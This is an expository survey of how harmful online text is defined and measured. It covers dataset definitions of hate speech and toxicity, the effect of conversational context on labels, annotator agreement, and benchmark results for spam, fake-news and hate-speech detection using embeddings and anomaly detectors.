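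Hate speech datasets also disagree about what hate speech includes, so a label's name is a poor guide to its contents. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares the definitions behind six of them, using "white men are trash" as a test case. The HateXplain dataset lists men and white people among its possible targets, the guidelines for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset exclude both, and Davidson's definition doesn't address whether they can be targets. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes an earlier study that represented each label by the average of its word vectors. Davidson's "hate speech" was very different from the "hate speech" of another Twitter dataset, but fairly close to the "identity hate" label in a third dataset.

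### Moving a classifier to another dataset

If the labels mean different things, a classifier trained on one dataset should do badly on another, and it usually does. Most studies that test this report F1, which combines precision and recall for one class into a number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

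Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.795 on OLID's test set, but only 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a hate speech dataset in three languages. About 88% of the English MLMA texts in the test count as offensive, so calling every text offensive would score about 0.47, which is higher than the trained classifier's score.

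Ren and colleagues attribute most of the loss to annotation standards, because OLID stresses swearing and direct insults, whereas MLMA includes much indirect discrimination without swearing. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of annotation standards. The MLMA texts came from searches for identity terms, and the OLID tweets from searches for phrases such as "she is" and for political words. The share of offensive texts also rose from 28% to 88%. Any of these differences could lower the score.

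Further training helped only a little. After training on 500 examples from English MLMA, the classifier scored 0.510 on that dataset, but its average score on OLID fell to 0.435, with three runs ranging from 0.248 to 0.686. Training on both datasets together kept the OLID score above 0.75, but the English MLMA score stayed between 0.51 and 0.54, not far above the score from labeling every text offensive.

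Other studies also find large losses:

- Ren and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of four English datasets in which macro-F1 fell by anything from 2 to 30 points.
- *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) reports training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on nine others. The average F1, weighted by class size, ranged from 0.363 for the worst training set to 0.656 for the best.
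- Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. It caught 94% of the abusive tweets in another dataset, but they judged the Wikipedia data ill suited to detecting sexist or racist ones.

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence here that definitions matter, because the same classifier did well on one kind of abuse and poorly on others.

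However, Khurana and colleagues found that classifiers did not tend to transfer best between datasets with similar definitions, which suggests that definitions are not the main obstacle. The best training set was the Dynamically Generated one, which is large and has a nearly even split between hateful and harmless texts. A classifier trained on it found about 90% of the hate speech in Davidson's dataset and 95% of that in HateXplain. This test counted only hateful texts, so it favored classifiers that readily label text as hateful. Still, the composition of a training set seems to matter at least as much as the definition behind it.

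An anomaly detector trains without labels, so it cannot learn one dataset's annotation habits in this way. This is an advantage, but those habits still affect its evaluation, because a score on OLID partly measures how well the detector finds swearing.

### Six questions to ask about a harm

Rauh and colleagues, at DeepMind, offer a way to sort out these differences. They wrote for people who test language models, but most of their six characteristics apply just as well to forum posts:

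- *Harm definition*: which effect on people should the measurement approximate?
- *Representation, allocation and capability*: does the text demean people for who they are, does a system share out jobs or loans unfairly, or does it work worse for some groups?
- *Instance or distribution*: does one text do harm by itself, or only many together? "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may not be.
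- *Context*: what text comes before, what is the application for, and what are the norms of the society around it?
- *Recipient*: does the harm fall on the people the text is about, its readers, its apparent author or society at large?
- *Demographic groups*: which groups does it affect, and how does the text refer to them?

Toxicity and hate speech differ largely in who is harmed. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity concerns readers who might leave a discussion. A stereotype can hurt the group it describes even if no one in that group reads it. A false story about a vaccine may mostly harm people who never saw it but catch the disease from someone who did.

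The question about instances matters more for spam because the harm often lies in a whole campaign, as with the four hundred clinic reviews.

Rauh and colleagues applied their six questions to 17 benchmarks for language models. Only four dealt with harm from single outputs, and most used short texts. They noticed that researchers often use the Perspective API as a ready-made measure of harm, although its documentation lists automated moderation among the uses to avoid. The questions don't settle which definition of harm is right, but they make it harder to adopt one without noticing. Rauh and colleagues call them imperfect abstractions that overlap.

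### Toxicity as an event

A more radical proposal is that a text is never toxic by itself. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025, revised 2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, assign toxicity to an event

*e* = (*x*, *C*, *a*),

where *x* is the text, *C* the context and *a* the audience, which may be one reader or a whole community. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the event. ν(*e*) is how strongly the audience feels that the text breaks a norm, and σ(*e*) is how much stress the text causes. The toxicity for that audience is

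τ(*e*) = *g*(ν(*e*), σ(*e*)).

The function *g* must never fall when either number rises, and it must be zero when either is zero. The product νσ is one option. The suggested measure for a group is a weighted average of τ over its members.

Suppose two people read "You people ruin every thread". A regular who knows the writer takes it as a joke, with ν = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. A newcomer whom others have been mocking all week takes it badly, with ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8. Multiplying ν by σ gives a toxicity of 0.02 for the regular and 0.72 for the newcomer. If both count equally, the group score is 0.37. If nine readers in ten are like the regular and one is like the newcomer, equal weights give 0.09. The score depends heavily on the weights, and Berezin and colleagues allow extra weight for vulnerable or directly targeted people.

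The best argument for this view is that a word's effect easily changes with place and time, which no list of bad words can account for. In *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) point out that "fag" means a cigarette in one country and is a slur in another, and that "nice" meant "foolish" in the fourteenth century.

Defining toxicity by stress is harder to accept. In an example from Berezin and colleagues, somebody sends an obscene insult in Chinese to a person who cannot read Chinese. The message causes no stress, so it gets a low toxicity score, though many moderators would want to remove it. The definition might also excuse abuse when the target is thick-skinned, or count ordinary criticism as toxic when a group is quick to take offence. Berezin and colleagues answer some of these objections. They require a perceived breach of norms as well as stress,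 warn against confusing stress with coordinated complaints, and separate measurement from enforcement, so a platform may still remove the Chinese message. But stress is difficult to measure on a forum, where heart rates are unavailable and angry replies are a rough substitute. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that watching users for signs of distress is intrusive.

Someone can reject stress as the measure and still accept that the text alone often doesn't determine whether a comment is toxic. Even this weaker claim is a problem for the two-step method, because its score depends on *x* and the normal background but not on who is reading.

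Berezin and colleagues accept that classifiers that receive only the text can estimate ν, provided their users say which context they are assuming. An anomaly detector is a worse substitute because it models how people usually write, whereas a social norm is a rule about how they should behave. On a forum where insults are common, the detector may therefore miss an insult and flag a polite post in Welsh.

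### Does negative sentiment count?

Some researchers widen the definition instead. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) built a personalised filter from large language models and counted three kinds of text as harmful: toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, which includes expressions of anger, frustration and despair. They concede that definitions of harm often leave out negative sentiment, but argue that it affects people's well-being.

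The test data for this category were 872 sentences from film reviews, of which 428 were negative. A critic who calls a film dull harms nobody. The same category would include a patient's complaint about a dirty ward and a post from someone in despair, who needs a reply more than they need the post filtered. Calling all of these texts harmful makes the term too broad.

Filtering out negative sentiment makes more sense as a personal preference. In the system Zhang and colleagues describe, users block or unblock a category by adding a definition or a few examples to the model's instructions. Someone who is grieving might reasonably want a feed without gloomy posts for a while, and those posts can be filtered out without anyone calling them harmful. The wide definition of harm still affects how to read the results. One of their models reached an F1 of 88.7% at separating harmful from benign text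 on the pooled benchmarks, but part of that score reflects recognising negative film reviews. Its F1 fell to 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon.

### How labels become anomalies

Benchmarks for anomaly detection inherit all these choices and add one more, because their makers must pick which class of an existing dataset to call anomalous. These examples come from the benchmarks of Cao and colleagues and Li and colleagues:

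| Dataset | Normal texts | Anomalies | Are the anomalies harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR2 | 2,068 statements rated "True" | 62 rated "Pants on Fire" | Yes, if people believe them |
| COVID-Fake | 1,120 real news items | 53 fake ones | Yes, if people believe them |
| OLID | 620 inoffensive tweets | 21 offensive ones | Some. One swear word is enough |
| Hate-Speech (Davidson) | 4,163 tweets | 124 with hate speech | Yes |
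| AG News | 94,427 items on business, sport and technology | 3,780 "World" items | No |
| Yelp reviews | 298,986 positive reviews | 17,938 negative ones | No |

LIAR2 contains about 23,000 political statements that fact-checkers rated for truth. The benchmark keeps only the two ends of the scale and drops the half-truths, which moderators would probably most want help with. Even so, Cao and colleagues suspect that telling the two ends apart requires outside knowledge that embeddings don't contain.

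In the COVID dataset, the real items came from verified outlets and the fake ones from tweets, posts and articles. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the style of an official announcement. That may be useful, but the detector would miss false claims written in that style and flag true claims written informally, such as a nurse's post.

AG News involves no harm. Li and colleagues treated its "World" section as the anomaly because it differs in meaning from the other sections. Yet the two example anomalies they print are about American stock prices and Indian shares, even though business news counts as normal. Their other anomalies include entertainment news, articles about food and texts that express fear. Only two of their eight datasets, both of spam, have anomalies that a moderator would want to remove. A high average score over all eight is therefore mostly evidence that embeddings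 separate topics and sentiment.

Offensive tweets are rare, so Zampieri and colleagues searched for words and phrases that often appear in them, and half of their tweets came from political searches such as "liberals" and "gun control". Every tweet in Davidson's dataset contains a term from a hate speech lexicon, though some of these terms are harmless, such as "bird". The normal tweets in both datasets therefore share much of their vocabulary with the harmful ones, which probably makes the datasets harder tests than a general forum, where most posts contain no such terms.

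Cao and colleagues seem to have used only the original test set of OLID, since their 620 normal tweets match the number of inoffensive tweets in it. They have only 21 anomalies from OLID, so each makes up nearly 5% of its class and any score is rough. Their 4,163 normal tweets from Davidson's data match the size of the "neither" class, which suggests that they left out the large class of tweets that are offensive but not hateful. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of how to evade hate speech detectors, instead used a version that merges the offensive tweets with the harmless ones. Detectors tested on that version mostly have to tell swearing from hate, which detectors tested on Cao and colleagues' version never have to do.

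### Is a written policy enough?

To moderate its own content, a platform needs a written policy, but not a definition of harm that suits every country and research group. Berezin and colleagues summarise Meta's policy as prohibiting direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics, but not attacks on ideas or institutions. The policy lists types of attack, such as dehumanising speech and calls for exclusion. A platform can decide whether "white men are trash" breaks its rules, write the decision down and train its moderators to apply it. Berezin and colleagues point out that a remark can be legal, against a platform's rules, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, without anybody being inconsistent.

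But a classifier does not necessarily learn the written policy behind its training labels. Khurana and colleagues used simple, obvious examples to test whether classifiers followed the definitions behind their training data, and most did not. Classifiers trained on HateXplain missed much of the hate speech, including attacks on groups named in the dataset's definition. Those trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset treated attacks on white people as hate speech, although the dataset's guidelines exclude them. Many of the training texts that contain "white" express white superiority, so the classifiers may have learned to link the word with hate.

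Some rules also depend on facts outside the post. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to judging incitement to hatred, lists context, speaker, intent, content, extent of the speech and likelihood of harm as factors to consider. A detector that receives only the text has direct access to the content and can only infer the other factors.

An anomaly detector also has no obvious place to put a policy. Suppose one platform allows swearing and another bans it, and both hold the same unlabelled archive. If they use the same encoder and detector, every post will get the same score on both. The stricter platform could delete the posts with swearing before it fits the detector, which is clean training with its own policy defining what counts as clean. The tweet about being free at last would then lose its nearest neighbours that contain swearing, and its score should rise. The rise may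 be small, because the archive will still contain many polite posts celebrating the end of exams, jobs and bad holidays.

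## How much does context change whether a text is harmful?

A platform that deletes every post with a swear word will also delete jokes between friends. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) gives the example of a Twitter user who rehearses an angry phone call about an unanswered email. A second user plays the person at the other end and replies, "I'm fucking hanging up now." The reply looks like an aggressive end to a real call when read on its own, but the first tweet shows that it is a joke.

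The preceding conversation is only one kind of context that can change a label. There are at least four others:

- *Speaker and target.* A slur from an outsider is an insult, but members of the group it names may use it among themselves as a sign of solidarity, as Berezin and colleagues point out.
- *The community's norms.* "I'm going to destroy you tonight" is ordinary talk on a chess forum and a threat on a forum for people going through a divorce.
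- *The date.* "The polling station has moved to the library" helps voters in the year of the move but misleads them once the station has moved back.
- *The person judging.* Berezin and colleagues note that annotators disagree even about "I don't like you".

Researchers who label the same texts with and without context have mostly varied only the conversation, often by showing or hiding a single comment, so we can learn little from their figures about the other four kinds of context.

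### The early test on Wikipedia

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) drew 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles, and gave them to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the *parent*, the comment being replied to. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, and their average, rounded to yes or no, became the label.

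With context, the label changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic, so the number of toxic comments rose from 11 to 16. Thirteen changes are too few to establish whether context generally increases the number of toxic labels, but the toxic share was also higher with context in a larger set. Workers labelled 10,000 random comments without context and another 10,000 with it, and the toxic share was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it. Because the two groups contain different comments, we can't tell from them how many labels context changed.

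A change in 5% of labels is large relative to the number of toxic comments, because most of the 250 comments were harmless to both groups. People who saw the context labeled 16 comments toxic. People who saw only the comment flagged 7 of those 16, plus 4 others. If the labels given in context are right, the people without context missed more than half of the toxic comments.

Some of the 13 changes may not be due to context, because the two groups contained different people. The experiment did not measure how many labels change when two groups work under identical conditions. Without context, workers labeled 4.4% of the small set toxic and 0.6% of the large one, though both were random samples of talk-page comments. At 0.6%, a sample of 250 should contain one or two toxic comments, but the small set had 11. Pools of 19 and 23 workers labeled the small set, and pools of about 200 and 300 labeled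 the large one, so the choice of workers may have affected the labels more than the context did.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also found no reliable gain from giving classifiers the parent comment. They tested every classifier against labels from people who had seen the parent. BERT's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 without the parent and between 0.73 and 0.75 with it. The Perspective API's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they put the parent in front of the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each test used a fifth of the comments labelled in context, and only about 30 of those were toxic, so a modest gain would have been hard to detect.

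### Does random sampling explain the small numbers?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggested that context could matter more in sarcastic conversations or in conversations about communities that often suffer abuse, and a random sample contains few of either.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, tested this on news comments. They showed new raters 10,000 random comments, each with its parent comment, and compared their labels with those of the original raters, who had not seen the parent. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure. They then trained a model to predict which comments depend on context, used it to pick 250 from an archive of two million, and drew another 250 at random. For these they used a looser measure, counting a comment as context-sensitive if seeing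 the parent shifted the share of raters who called it toxic by more than the two rater groups' combined standard errors. 39.6% of the picked comments were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of the random ones.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, searched Reddit for hate words and collected 6,846 pairs of a parent comment and a reply. Workers labelled each reply as hate, neutral or *counter-hate*, meaning that it challenges hate in another comment. Showing the workers the parent comment changed 38.3% of the labels. "You're a sick person" looks like hate by itself, but in its thread it rebukes someone for an obscene remark. Of the replies labelled counter-hate in context, only 26% got that label without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. A system that removes hate based on the words alone would therefore also remove some replies that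 argue against hate.

Menini and colleagues labelled 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. They labelled 1,472 of these abusive without context and 800 with it, so at least 672 labels changed.

| Work | Texts | Selection | Labels that changed | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Random | 5.2% | Towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Random | 5.3% | Away from toxic |
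| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | Tweets with an earlier tweet in the thread | At least 8.4% | Away from abusive |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | Hate words | 38.3% | Both ways |

Random sampling seems to explain a good part of the low figures, though the Reddit number is not strictly comparable because three labels leave more room for change than two. Counting changes across all labels, not just the toxic ones, explains some of the rest. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reexamined the news comments and found that the original raters had called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while the raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. Most of the toxic labels disappeared, even though about 95% of all labels stayed the same. The raters were again different people, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to context.

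The direction of the change is less settled. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also reports changes mainly from toxic to non-toxic, and attributes this to the mostly positive or neutral tone of the surrounding conversations. The Twitter result is the most convincing, because Menini and colleagues used the same pool of workers to label tweets with and without context, about three months apart. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39 once workers could see the conversation. Friends on Twitter swear at each other for fun, while Wikipedia editors perhaps do so less and insult each other more politely, as with the sarcastic "Great argument!" that one of them posted in reply to an insult. That would explain why context made Wikipedia comments look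 worse and tweets look better, but nobody has tested it.

### What happens when a model receives the conversation

If seeing the parent message changes people's judgments of whether a reply is harmful, a classifier that receives the parent should improve. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that features of the surrounding conversation can greatly improve the detection of abusive replies. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier gains of 2 to 6 F1 points from adding context, but warns that generic context often has no effect or makes results worse.

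Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of parent comments and replies in English and Danish, once with the parent and once without. Adding the parent raised the F1 on hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67 for the best model but lowered it for the other three, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37. The coders saw both comments, so the parent could in principle help to predict their labels. A likely reason that it mostly didn't is that only about 1,100 of the replies were hateful, and probably few of those labels depended on the parent.

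The results of Xenos and colleagues fit this explanation. When they also gave the Perspective API the parent comment, they saw a clear drop in its error only on comments where context had shifted the share of toxic votes by at least 20 percentage points. The benefit disappeared across all comments because most don't depend on context.

Yue and Vance tested seven large language models on news comments and found that all of them tend to mistake the word "you" for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

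People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Yue and Vance expected that the parent comment might help, since it shows that "you" is the person being answered. But among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when Haiku received the parent comment. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also widened the gap.

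Models have trouble with changes in the rules too. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four language models the same texts under three rules, which covered explicit wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for doing harm. The models often gave the same verdict when the rules called for different ones, especially the rules on intent and instructions. They also flagged joking or quoted language that the wording rule exempted. The study took its reference answers from fixed thresholds on another language model's scores, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, although the answers agreed substantially with human judgements on a sample.

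### When the judges disagree

Several of these studies treat the label given in context as the truth, but people who see the same context still disagree. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

When Dencker and colleagues' trained coders judged whether a text was hateful, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 for the English tweets and 0.58 for the larger Danish set. They shared a codebook and could see the parent text, yet on the English tweets they disagreed just over half as often as chance would predict. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, so seeing the parent text did not increase agreement among their workers.

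Other agreement figures are less impressive than they look. In the news comments of Xenos and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time, but nearly all the comments were harmless, and raters who called everything harmless would have agreed even more. Yu and colleagues reached an alpha of at least 0.6 on their test comments after repeatedly discarding the judgements of whichever annotator a statistical model rated least competent. This removes careless annotators, but it may also remove people who reliably see an insult that others miss, and the team acknowledges that the test data may have lost controversial comments as a result.

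A classifier can predict the share of people who would call a text harmful, rather than a single label. A majority vote treats three votes in five the same as five in five, and two in five the same as none. Xenos and colleagues use shares for this reason. They cite earlier work on Wikipedia comments in which classifiers trained on shares did better than those trained on majority labels, even at giving yes-or-no answers. Shares also show the effect of context in more detail. For the reply "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", the share was 37% without the parent comment and 80% with it.

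The number of raters per comment can change a study's findings. Yue and Vance measured how much more often toxic comments draw toxic replies than other comments do. For the same comments, the ratio was 2.39 when they used all of each comment's raters and 1.63 when they used only one.

A share of everybody's votes can still hide the people a text is about. Suppose a tenth of the raters belong to the group that a joke targets. If 80% of them find it harmful, and 5% of the others do, the overall share is

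0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A system that predicts 12.5% describes the crowd accurately but is badly wrong about the target. This is the argument for predicting a particular group's judgement, and Berezin and colleagues' definition of toxicity allows for it by assigning a separate value to each audience. This approach takes considerable work, because somebody has to record who the raters are, recruit enough of them from each group and decide whose judgement counts for which post. Members of a group also disagree, so the group's view is itself a distribution.

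### The limit on any detector that receives only the text

Suppose the reply "Nice one, genius" appears 100 times on a forum. Seventy are banter between friends, and 30 mock someone who has just asked for help. All 100 copies get the same vector and therefore the same score, so the system either wrongly flags the 70 replies that are banter or misses the 30 that are mockery, depending on whether that score is above or below the threshold.

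Flagging some of the copies at random doesn't help. If the system flags each copy with probability *a*, the expected number of errors is

70*a* + 30(1 − *a*) = 30 + 40*a*,

which is smallest at *a* = 0, where the system flags nothing and misses all 30. In general, if a share *q* of the copies is harmful, no rule that uses only the text can get the error rate on them below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. The moderator can only choose which error to make. Flagging all 100 is worthwhile if a missed insult costs more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much as a false alarm. Among these copies the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because every harmful reply ties with every harmless one.

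A better encoder cannot separate the harmful copies of the reply from the harmless ones. It may place the reply closer to other sarcastic remarks, but it will give all 100 copies the same embedding. Labels help only a little. A supervised probe could learn that about 30% of the copies are harmful and flag all or none of them, depending on which error is less serious, but it still could not identify which ones are harmful. An anomaly detector without labels cannot learn even that percentage, and if the copies are in its training data, it will probably classify them all as normal.

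Most longer posts appear only once, so nobody can count how often the same words are harmful. The limit still applies, because the same text would get the same score if a different person posted it in a different thread. It probably matters most for short replies, which leave out the most context. A system can still identify some of the posts it is likely to get wrong. The best model from Xenos and colleagues predicted from the comment alone whether its label would depend on context, with an AUROC of 0.80, so a platform could send those comments to a moderator who can read the thread.

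The OLID dataset includes the tweet "@USER #metoo are all racist!", which Cao and colleagues call ambiguous without the speaker's intent or the conversation around it. It could be an attack on the movement against sexual harassment, a sarcastic imitation of somebody who had just made that attack, or a complaint from a woman who felt that the movement had ignored women of her race. The placeholder "@USER" also hides whom the writer was addressing.

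Cao and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on such tweets. Embeddings may not fully capture sarcasm and subtle hostility, and the label often depends on the surrounding discussion. A better encoder might fix the first problem, for instance by separating this tweet from the normal ones that the OpenAI embedding places it among. But if one person posted those words as an accusation and another as a parody, the encoder would still give both tweets the same embedding.

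## How well do frozen embeddings find spam, false news and hate speech?

Most harmful texts are less ambiguous than the #metoo tweet. Adverts for cheap pills and prize draws can usually be recognised by their wording, so a detector that receives only the text has a fair chance of finding them. Three benchmarks have measured how well the two-step method detects harmful text. Cao and colleagues tested it on spam, false news and abusive tweets, using contaminated training data. The other two benchmarks, by Li and colleagues and by Xiao and Fan, used clean training data and included no harmful text other than spam.

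### Six datasets and 64 combinations

For TAD-Bench, Cao and colleagues took two existing datasets each of spam, false news and abusive tweets, and discarded harmful texts until about 3% of each dataset was harmful. They left the texts unedited because an odd symbol or link might be what makes a text anomalous. They then paired eight encoders with eight detectors from the PyOD library, kept the default settings, and averaged each AUROC over five runs. The detectors are kNN, LOF, the one-class SVM, the isolation forest, HBOS, ECOD, its close relative COPOD, and iNNE, which isolates texts with spheres of different sizes instead of straight cuts.

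| Dataset | Harmful texts | Best AUROC of 64 | Best combination | Median AUROC with ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 | 0.96 | OpenAI large, COPOD | 0.92 |
| COVID fake news | 53 | 0.95 | OpenAI large, kNN | 0.80 |
| SMS spam | 144 | 0.88 | OpenAI ada, ECOD | 0.65 |
| LIAR2 (false political claims) | 62 | 0.79 | OpenAI ada, kNN | 0.65 |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 124 | 0.64 | OpenAI small, kNN | 0.44 |
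| OLID (offensive tweets) | 21 | 0.56 | OpenAI small, kNN | 0.49 |

The best score overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a moderator without labels could not know which of the 64 combinations to pick. The last column shows ECOD's median score over the eight encoders, which is closer to what a moderator might get. ECOD has no settings to tune, and Cao and colleagues rank it among their top three detectors.

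Frozen embeddings work best on email spam. ECOD scores at least 0.87 with seven of the eight encoders, including 0.95 with the compact all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only 0.73 with BERT. Much of this spam is obvious, like the misspelt advert for prescription drugs.

The two false-news datasets give different results. The detectors do well on the COVID items, but they may mostly be detecting official prose. On LIAR2, ECOD's score ranges from 0.50 to 0.72 depending on the encoder. Even the best result, 0.79, is not good evidence that the method can separate true claims from false ones, because much of the score probably comes from subject and phrasing. For example, a rumour about a celebrity's secret arrest differs in both from a senator's claim about unemployment, regardless of which is true.

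On abusive tweets, a typical combination of encoder and detector does no better than guessing. Even after Cao and colleagues searched for better detector settings, only three of the 64 combinations scored above 0.6 on hate speech, and all three used kNN with an OpenAI encoder.

### Could the scores on abusive tweets be luck?

OLID contributes 21 offensive tweets, and a score based on so few can easily move by several points. Suppose a detector ranks texts completely at random. Its AUROC will be 0.5 on average, but it will vary from one sample of texts to the next. With *m* harmful and *n* normal texts, and no ties, the standard error is

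√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)].

For OLID, with *m* = 21 and *n* = 620, the standard error is √(642 / 156,240), or about 0.064. Roughly 95% of random rankings would score within two standard errors of 0.5, between 0.37 and 0.63. The best default score on OLID, 0.56, is less than one standard error above chance, so it gives no reason to think the detector found anything. Running the detector five times on the same tweets does not reduce this error, because it only averages out the detector's own randomness.

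When harmful texts are rare, the formula gives a standard error of about 1/√(12*m*), so the number of harmful texts matters far more than the number of normal ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 210 offensive tweets. OLID has about 14,200 tweets, most of them inoffensive, so a larger sample could have included that many offensive tweets at the same 3% rate.

Picking the best of many results makes a high score by chance even more likely. If 64 detectors ranked OLID at random and independently, the best would score about 0.65 on average. The real combinations are far from independent, since many share an encoder or a detector, so their best score by chance should be lower. Still, when Cao and colleagues searched over settings, the top OLID score rose to 0.65, which could also be due to chance.

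 The gain could easily be the luck of the search.

Searching for better settings does not reliably improve results. The one-class SVM with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 0.96 on email spam at its default settings but 0.69 after the search, presumably because the search did not include the default value of γ. A moderator without labels could not have told which version was better.

The hate speech figures are more reliable. With 124 hateful tweets and 4,163 normal ones, the standard error at chance is about 0.026, so the best score of 0.64 is more than five standard errors above 0.5. Even the best of 64 random rankings would hardly ever score that high. The signal is real but weak, because a hateful tweet ranks above a normal one less than two times in three.

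Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain the low scores. COPOD scores 0.37 on hate speech with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, nearly five standard errors below chance, so something about the tweets makes the hateful ones tend to rank as more normal than the rest.

### Why some detectors do worse than guessing

The lowest scores are on SMS spam, where kNN gets 0.23 with OpenAI's small encoder and 0.17 with its large one. A score of 0.17 means that kNN rates a legitimate message as more anomalous than a spam message about five times in six. But ECOD gets 0.88 on the same messages with OpenAI's ada encoder.

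Cao and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that spam tends to form compact clusters, which they attributed to repeated patterns such as links, phone numbers and heavy punctuation. The hateful and offensive tweets were scattered among the normal ones. The clusters plausibly explain kNN's scores on spam, though the paper doesn't make this connection and recommends kNN for spam. As with the near-copies at (4,4), a spam message with more than *k* close neighbours gets a low anomaly score from kNN, and PyOD's default *k* is 5. Legitimate messages cover topics as varied as dinner, trains and football, so they probably lie further apart. ECOD ignores neighbours, and spam makes up only about 3% of the data, so the spam can still hold the most extreme 3% of the values in many dimensions.

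Hate speech shows the opposite pattern. These are the AUROCs with OpenAI's large encoder:

| Dataset | kNN | ECOD |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.40 |

One untested explanation for the second row is that the hateful tweets are thinly scattered near the middle of the data. Each would have few close neighbours, which raises its kNN score, but no extreme values, which lowers its ECOD score. The lexicon search used to collect Davidson's dataset may contribute, because the lexicon's harmless terms may have brought in normal tweets on more subjects than the hateful tweets cover.

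A score far below chance contains information. COPOD gets 0.30 on hate speech with stella, a mid-sized encoder, and reversing that ranking would give 0.70, which beats the best of the 64 combinations. But the moderator would need labels to know that the ranking should be reversed, and would then treat the most ordinary tweets as the most suspicious. The same reversal on email spam would turn a score of 0.93 into 0.07.

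Average ranks hide these reversals. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, kNN and iNNE had the best average ranks across the six datasets with the three OpenAI encoders. kNN is a reasonable choice for false news and hate speech, but on SMS spam it is worse than having no detector, so the average rank is a poor guide to choosing a filter for text messages.

### The same emails with clean training

If spam looks normal because other spam surrounds it, removing spam from the training data should make it easier to detect. Email offers a fairly good test, because Cao and colleagues used the same 3,578 emails that Li and colleagues had prepared, and both teams ran detectors on them with the same large OpenAI encoder.

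LOF scored 0.40 with spam in the training data and 0.93 without it. ECOD, which does not use neighbouring points, changed little, from 0.95 to 0.93. Li and colleagues report exactly the same figure, 0.9263, for LOF and ECOD without spam, which might be a copying error. But LUNAR, which relies on neighbours as LOF does, also scored 0.93, so LOF's improvement is probably real. The isolation forest fell from 0.90 to 0.69, which fits its known weakness when trained on clean data.

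Published spam-detection scores therefore depend partly on someone having removed the spam from the training data. Neighbour methods seem to work on these emails only when this has been done.

Li and colleagues compared 19 methods on eight datasets and averaged three runs. Sixteen were two-step methods, pairing eight detectors with either BERT or the large OpenAI encoder. The other three, including DATE and CVDD, process the text from end to end. The main results on spam were:

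| Method | Email AUROC | Email AUPRC | SMS AUROC | SMS AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATE | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| LOF, OpenAI large | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| LUNAR, OpenAI large | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
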